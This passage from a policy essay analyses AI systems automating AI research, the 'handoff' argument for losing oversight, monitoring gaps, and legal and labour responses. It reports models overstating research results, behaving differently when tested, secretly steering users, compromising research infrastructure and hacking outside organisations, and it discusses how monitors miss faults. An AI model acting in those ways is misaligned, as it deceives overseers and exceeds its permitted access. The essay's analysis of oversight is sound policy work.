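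Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal index of capability had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing and investment in its organisation.

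In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). He may have used the term loosely to mean any help AI gives in building its successor, or something may have changed in the few weeks after the October report. The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements.

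In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested the hardest part of AI research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method.

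AI models can speed up research even if they have no good ideas of their own. If people supply the ideas and agents do the engineering, a company can try many more ideas. But it still depends on its researchers, so the feedback is much weaker than in full recursive self-improvement.

### The handoff argument

Automated research could become dangerous well before it is complete. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" for the gradual transfer of AI research to AI agents, which ends when no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises it. Their argument has five steps:

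1. Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend.
2. Companies still give agents more of the research, then the checking, and eventually the decisions.
3. People see a smaller share of what the agents do and understand less of it.
4. A misaligned agent could therefore influence how the company trains or tests the next model without anyone noticing.
5. The next model could have the same fault and be more capable.

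AI companies themselves acknowledge the risk. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay "An Alien Mind" (September 2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns AI Is Beating Humans at Key Tasks* (2026) quotes him as saying that "no one is prepared". He published the essay on the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was accelerating its research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that he wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. OpenAI admitted in its post that it didn't know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Such warnings can advertise a product's power, but telling customers that nobody can fully control it also gives them a reason not to buy it.

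Testing doesn't solve the problem, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

The second step is partly true, since agents already write most of the code and do most of the monitoring. But Apollo's summary overstates their role in describing safety assessments and deployment decisions as increasingly made by agents. Apollo bases this on the work that Claude "leads", but people still approve the results of that work, and Apollo acknowledges later in the same report that people still make the important decisions about whether to go ahead. Apollo also cites OpenAI to support its claim that companies expect a complete handoff in 2027 or 2028, but OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated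 researcher that people supervise.

In the third step, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of those. Pistillo and colleagues therefore estimate that people review at most 0.0001% of all transcripts. The estimate covers dedicated safety reviews on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so it leaves out engineers who read their own agents' work.

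A low share isn't necessarily bad, because most flags may be false alarms that later filters correctly remove. The important number is how many serious problems get past every check, and nobody has published it. Anthropic said it hadn't extensively tested its summarising and human-review steps. Apollo suggests planting known flaws to see whether reviewers catch them, much as American airport security tests screeners with images of fake weapons. This is a sensible test, although Apollo already does similar work on the companies' automated monitors and could expect more business from it.

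Responding quickly is another difficulty. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor sent an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but stopping the agent took two and a half hours. A large incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years, though a company would surely move staff to the problem in an emergency.

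People may also approve things without really examining them. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which, 86% of the time, participants chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. Companies have a reason to remove even this check, because the remaining human steps delay everything else. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for someone to respond.

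### How a fault could spread

The last two steps are the least certain, because nobody has shown a harmful aim passing unnoticed through several generations of frontier models. To illustrate the risk with invented numbers, suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious fault, and every later generation inherits it. Without effective checks, the chance that the tenth generation has a fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

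Now suppose the company examines every generation and has a 50% chance of finding and removing each fault, whether old or new. The chance that a fault remains after ten generations falls to about 5%, because a fault remains only if every check since it appeared has missed it. If half of all faults are of a kind the checks always miss, the chance is about 22%.

| Checks on each generation | Chance of a serious fault in the tenth |
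|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Catch everything except half of the kinds of fault | 22% |
| Catch any fault half the time, independently | 5% |

Checks that fail independently protect the company far better than checks that tend to miss the same faults, even if every check catches half of all new faults. This is the strongest reason to worry about AI checking AI. An agent and its monitor may come from the same company, have learned from similar data and miss the same faults. Adding a fifth automated monitor may do less good than adding one outside expert who works in a different way.

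### Replies to the argument

The most common reply is that people still set the direction. OpenAI says people choose its research priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its agents produce. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's November post still described people as central to AI development. Anthropic does not report any kind of research work that Claude does fully autonomously.

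This reply is accurate about the present and answers any claim that the companies have already lost control of their research, but it is less reassuring about next year. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't said which ones. Publishing a short list of decisions that AI may not make would commit companies to practices they now only describe.

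OpenAI also argues that an automated researcher can do safety research. If AI speeds up all research, it speeds up alignment work too. Suppose that, without AI's help, a dangerous level of capability is 30 months away and the necessary safety work will take 24. If AI doubles the pace of both, the safety work takes 12 months and the dangerous capability arrives in 15, so the safety work still finishes in time. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but speeds up safety work by only a fifth, the safety work takes 20 months and finishes five months late.

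The slower case is quite likely. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks, and a benchmark score is much easier to specify than a trustworthy motive. People also have to check safety research done by an AI whose alignment is in doubt, which takes up some of the time the AI saves. Even so, agents can already help with practical parts of safety work, such as finding security holes and running more tests, and companies should use them for these tasks whatever they decide about the others.

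A third reply is that companies can stop when something goes wrong, and OpenAI has done so. In July, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, it restricted work on its Astra model because of possible critical hacking abilities. Computing power for models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but OpenAI found that use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop. The company showed it could restrict a particular model, but slowing research as a whole is harder because researchers quickly find other uses for idle chips.

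METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had in July. METR had reached a similar view of misalignment more generally in its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

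METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection weakens as models improve, and METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. An assessment of the July models is therefore a poor guide to the risk from the following summer's models.

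### Fears among the staff

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

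OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and said that Anthropic itself might slow down or hold models back.

Employees have seen evidence that outsiders haven't, and many of them would lose money if their company stopped, so their fears deserve attention. But a report of what "many" employees believe doesn't show how many disagree. Anthropic is right about the risk of internal use. Keeping a model off the market protects the public from criminal misuse, but if the handoff argument is correct, the model's most dangerous use is helping to build its successor, which doesn't require releasing it. The public would also know less about an unreleased model.

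### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

The day after that report, Axios published *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026). It reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Sam Altman spoke in favor of keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

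Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

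Amodei's distinction is reasonable, because someone can let AI drive a car or read a scan without wanting it to run a country. Some employees' opinions about the distant future are also not company policy. His rivals' position is less different than it sounded. Mark Zuckerberg expects Meta to give some computing power to AI that improves itself, and OpenAI's agents now work almost six days for every day its researchers work.

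The distinction between delegating ordinary tasks and handing over governing power is hardest to apply in AI research. Thousands of seemingly ordinary choices, such as which data to use in a training run, together determine the next model's goals and how well people can monitor it. No voter would expect to be consulted about any one of these choices. A company that sensibly delegates them to AI one at a time could therefore hand over something close to governing power without ever deciding to.

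## How governments and courts have responded

Officials have treated the companies' goals as a security matter, an economic opportunity, a threat to jobs and, occasionally, marketing. Officials who see a race with China want to help the companies go faster, while those who expect mass unemployment may want to tax them. Most of the main measures don't depend on whether anyone builds AGI.

| Measure | What it asks for | Binding? | Assumes the companies will succeed? |
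|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission's recommendation (2024) | Congress funds a race to AGI | No | Yes |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Federal bill on job reporting (2025) | Listed companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their jobs | Not law | No |
| Federal bill on advanced AI risk (2025) | Developers submit their most advanced systems for government testing | Not law | Partly; it prepares for superintelligence |
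| EU code of practice (2025) | Signatories assess and reduce four severe risks | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind it is binding | No |
| China's AI Plus policy (2025) | Officials spread AI through the economy | On officials, with no fines for companies | No |
| White House accord (2026) | Companies adopt internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No | No |

The view that these claims are marketing has led to few measures, but one case closely resembles the automation claim. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The Commission said DoNotPay had never tested whether its AI performed as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. A chief executive who predicts that AI will soon do most legal work is harder to pursue this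 way, because he isn't describing a product that anyone can buy and test.

### What senators heard

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages by theme and found three assumptions that industry witnesses voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are building it in line with American values.

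Leach's best evidence is that qualifications disappeared between hearings. Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't. At the next hearing Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". The computer scientist Stuart Russell estimated AGI's cash value at $14 quadrillion or more, which Leach calculates is 222 times that of the American stock market. He didn't explain the estimate at the hearing.

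Leach's broader claim, that the industry shaped what senators thought possible, is less well supported. She writes that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but her own list puts only eight of the 21 solely in that category, and another five had partial or past ties to it. She also gives examples without counting how often each assumption came up. And belief that AI was inevitable didn't prevent proposals for strict rules. Altman asked for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences for the most capable models, and Blumenthal later proposed a licensing scheme with the Republican senator Josh Hawley. The belief mainly ruled out a pause, which Blumenthal said he didn't think was "going to happen".

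Leach regards AGI as hype, partly because she thinks models only copy patterns in their training data. That view is hard to reconcile with the original mathematics AI produced in 2026. But a legislator should still ask for evidence of a promised benefit, whether or not the technology is impressive.

### From a Manhattan Project to self-policing

Among official bodies, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the companies' goals most literally. In November 2024, it put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, named after the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, first among its recommendations. It called for long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the highest defence priority for their supplies. The plan assumed that AGI was achievable and that getting there first would be decisive.

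In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, warned that a US Manhattan Project for AGI could provoke China into sabotaging it. The need for government funding also soon became a weaker reason for such a project. The original Manhattan Project cost very roughly $30 billion in today's money, less than a tenth of what big technology companies now invest in AI infrastructure each year.

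The White House has seen AI mostly as an economic and strategic opportunity. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI also addressed labour disruption, but the AGORA policy database now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Donald Trump's July 2025 plan called winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. His administration has been less certain about oversight. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed an oversight order in June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because of concerns about a similar policy.

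After AI agents hacked several outside organisations over the summer, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
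- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- A committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", Dario Amodei called it only "a start", and the presidential adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws, but *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

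The September text had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for the controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their commitment on the board committees is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have the committees meet by the same date.

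Hiring an auditor is easy to verify, which makes these dates better than most AI promises. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start work before the standards are due, and each company will adopt its own standards, whereas a financial auditor checks a firm's accounts against rules the firm didn't write. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, but until those exist, a company could pass its audit by setting easy standards for itself. Apollo's Pistillo and colleagues propose a government standard for reporting how much of their AI research companies hand over to AI, which would at least make the companies' reports comparable.

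On the day he signed the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the term therefore now includes software as simple as a spam filter. A future law that used the term carelessly could apply to almost any software, or only to systems that do not yet exist.

### Two bills and a state law

Hawley took the companies' forecasts more seriously in two bills he introduced in 2025. One, with the Democrat Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI, and the department would publish the results. This would fill the biggest gap in the layoff counts, which miss jobs that employers never advertise. But the figures would still depend on employers to say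 what caused each decision. New York has asked companies since March 2025 whether automation contributed to mass layoffs, and in the first months none said yes.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed that developers submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing. A developer that released a system without taking part would risk a fine of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover the risks of loss of control, weaponisation, and damage to competition and labour markets. A laboratory can't test a model's effect on wages the way it can test whether the model helps someone make a weapon, because the effect on wages depends on thousands of employers.

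By mid-November 2026 Congress had not regulated AI, though Swenson (2026) expected in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that this might change after the Democrats won back control. Congress may also override state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* describes a White House proposal to do this, which had not been enacted when AGORA collected it in July.

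The most important of those laws is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

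SB 53 mainly affects what AI companies say. A company that publishes a safety plan and then misleads the public about following it can now be fined, where before it risked only its reputation. The maximum fine is low, at $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The law doesn't mention AGI as a goal or limit how capable a model may be.

### Europe, China and the United Nations

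The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than the Californian law. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and requires signatories to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept and, if a model exceeds that level, reduce the risk or withhold the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has allowed fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

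The code requires loss of control to be investigated now but doesn't predict when it might happen. Job loss isn't among the four risks. The hacking incidents may also have exposed a gap in what the Act covers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to its summary of a Euronews report, which said that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information and that legal experts disagreed about whether the Act applied.

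The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and written with help from more than 100 experts, advises governments but is not binding. Published in February, it predicted that AI would automate many cognitive tasks but found no clear effect on total employment, only early signs of weaker demand for junior workers in some exposed jobs. It also said current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. That last assessment was reasonable in February, before the summer's incidents. Pistillo and colleagues class those incidents as "bounded" losses of control, meaning people could still contain the damage, perhaps at great cost.

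China's government has focused mainly on spreading the AI that already exists. Its AI Plus policy of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields from manufacturing to public services. Most of the policy would still make sense if AI stopped improving now. It sets no date for AGI, even though Alibaba and DeepSeek call AGI their goal.

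The policy also directs officials to assess the risk to employment and steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. Chinese labour law protects some workers as well. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company couldn't lawfully dismiss a map-data worker just because it had switched to AI, since the switch was its own business decision. Such rulings protect people who already have a contract, but they may make employers more reluctant to hire new graduates.

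In September 2026, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Pistillo and colleagues quote his warning that AI could move so fast that people can no longer "intervene when needed". Amodei also called for cooperation (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*).

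Taken literally, Altman's standard would stop OpenAI's own work, since the company admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Proposing it to the Security Council also carried little risk for OpenAI, because the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution, and a year earlier Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the council that America rejected centralised global governance of AI. A promise to meet a published test before training each new model would have constrained OpenAI more, and the company could have made it without a council vote.

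### The lawsuit that quotes the executives

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the defendants' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction". The complaint also cites the passage in Anthropic's prospectus about uninsurable damage. That warning helps protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, but it may now support the nonprofits' case.

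To win, the nonprofits have to clear several hurdles under California law:

1. They must have lost money or property themselves. Swenson reports that they say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the harm, a kind of loss that California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023.
2. They must show an unlawful or unfair business practice. Bot Mutiny lists five that the complaint calls unlawful: recursive self-improvement, developing AGI or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack others, and deploying systems that can escape control.
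3. For the public nuisance claim, they must show that each company's conduct substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health or property of many people.
4. They must persuade the judge that the harm is likely to continue and that a freeze is a suitable remedy.

The second and fourth hurdles are the hardest to clear. No law bans building AGI, so the nonprofits have to argue that the attempt is a nuisance because of the harm it might lead to. Judges can order people to stop something before it does harm, but they usually require the danger to be specific and probable. California's courts may also decline such cases when a ruling would require them to set complex economic policy, as freezing a whole industry surely would.

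The executives' statements are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, and courts generally let plaintiffs use a company's authorised statements against it. But these statements help plaintiffs less than they seem to, because Altman made his 2015 remark before OpenAI existed, and a personal guess of 25% doesn't show that the real risk is 25%. They are still awkward for the defence, because a company that tells the judge its chief executive was only speculating will find it harder to ask investors to trust his other forecasts.

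The nonprofits have a much better case on hacking. Their complaint describes agents that gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If they can prove these events, a judge could restrict how companies test and deploy agents without deciding whether AGI is possible. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on any of the nonprofits' claims.

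Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. After Florida's request in September, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. OpenAI has reason to show a judge that it can restrain itself, though the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the pause. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes another suit that accuses the companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown, so OpenAI must be careful about agreeing on any restraint with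 its competitors.

### Policies for job loss

The companies have suggested several ways to help people who lose work to AI. In October 2025 Anthropic published a list of ideas sorted by how severe the disruption might be. The list included retraining grants for every case, taxes on computing or AI output for moderate disruption, and national investment funds with stakes in AI for the fastest disruption. Sorting the ideas this way is sensible because nobody knows how severe the disruption will be.

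In 2025, Amodei suggested taxing AI companies about 3% of their revenue to fund a universal basic income, but this would raise far less than the program would need. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, while 3% of Anthropic's current annual revenue is about $2 billion. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic reached the combined annual revenue of $2.79 trillion in Peterson's hardest case, the tax would raise $84 billion a year, or $27 a month for each adult.

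A tax on AI companies would miss much of the gain from automation, which goes to other firms and their customers. If a firm replaces a $60,000 employee with $6,000 of AI, a 3% tax on the AI company's revenue brings in $180, while the government loses about $9,200 in payroll taxes. If the firm keeps the $54,000 it saves as profit, the existing 21% corporate tax collects about $11,300. If competition forces the firm to cut its prices, its customers gain, and only a tax on their spending or income would reach that gain. Taxes on profits and consumption therefore suit this problem better than a tax on AI, which would also discourage tools that help people keep their jobs.

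Shared ownership would give people an income from AI even if their labour lost its value. Altman proposed in 2021 that large companies pay 2.5% of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for all adults. At valuations of $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, those two companies alone would contribute $86 billion in the first year, or about $330 per adult. The advantage of payment in shares is that the fund grows only if the companies do. A government that bought the shares at today's prices would be betting public money on the automation claim.

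Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A paralegal who goes from $60,000 to $44,000 might receive half the difference, or $8,000 a year, for two years. The United States had a small programme like this for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that the programme got people back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. Wage insurance would suit the call-centre workers who moved to lower-paid jobs, but it pays nothing to someone who can't find a job.

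Retraining programmes work best when they train people for particular employers who are already hiring, while general courses often achieve little. Rapid automation would make even good programmes risky, because AI might be able to do the new job before the student finishes the course.

| Policy | If AI displaces few people | If AI displaces many |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI's effects on jobs | Cheap, and corrects false alarms | Gives early warning |
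| Wage insurance | Costs little, because few people claim it | Helps only those who find other work |
| Retraining with employers | Useful for ordinary changes in demand | May prepare people for jobs that also disappear |
| Tax on AI revenue | Discourages useful tools | Raises far too little for a basic income at 3% |
| Public fund paid in AI companies' shares | Grows slowly but risks little public money | Gives people who live on wages part of the gains |
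| Universal basic income | Very expensive, and people may work less | Supports people whose labour nobody needs |

Better job data, wage insurance and employer-linked training are worth having even if the automation claim is wrong, because people also lose jobs to trade, recessions and older technology. The case for a basic income depends much more on the claim. In a trial that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years and worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group. That reduction is a drawback while employers still need workers, but it would hardly matter if AI replaced most of them.

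Governments could prepare for mass job losses without having to predict them, by passing laws that take effect only if losses reach a set level. American states already extend unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment rises far enough. Congress could add larger payments, funded by new taxes, with both starting only if the share of adults in work falls by, say, five percentage points and stays that low for a year. Companies that expect such a fall could support the law now, and it should also be acceptable to companies that doubt it will happen, since they would expect to pay nothing.
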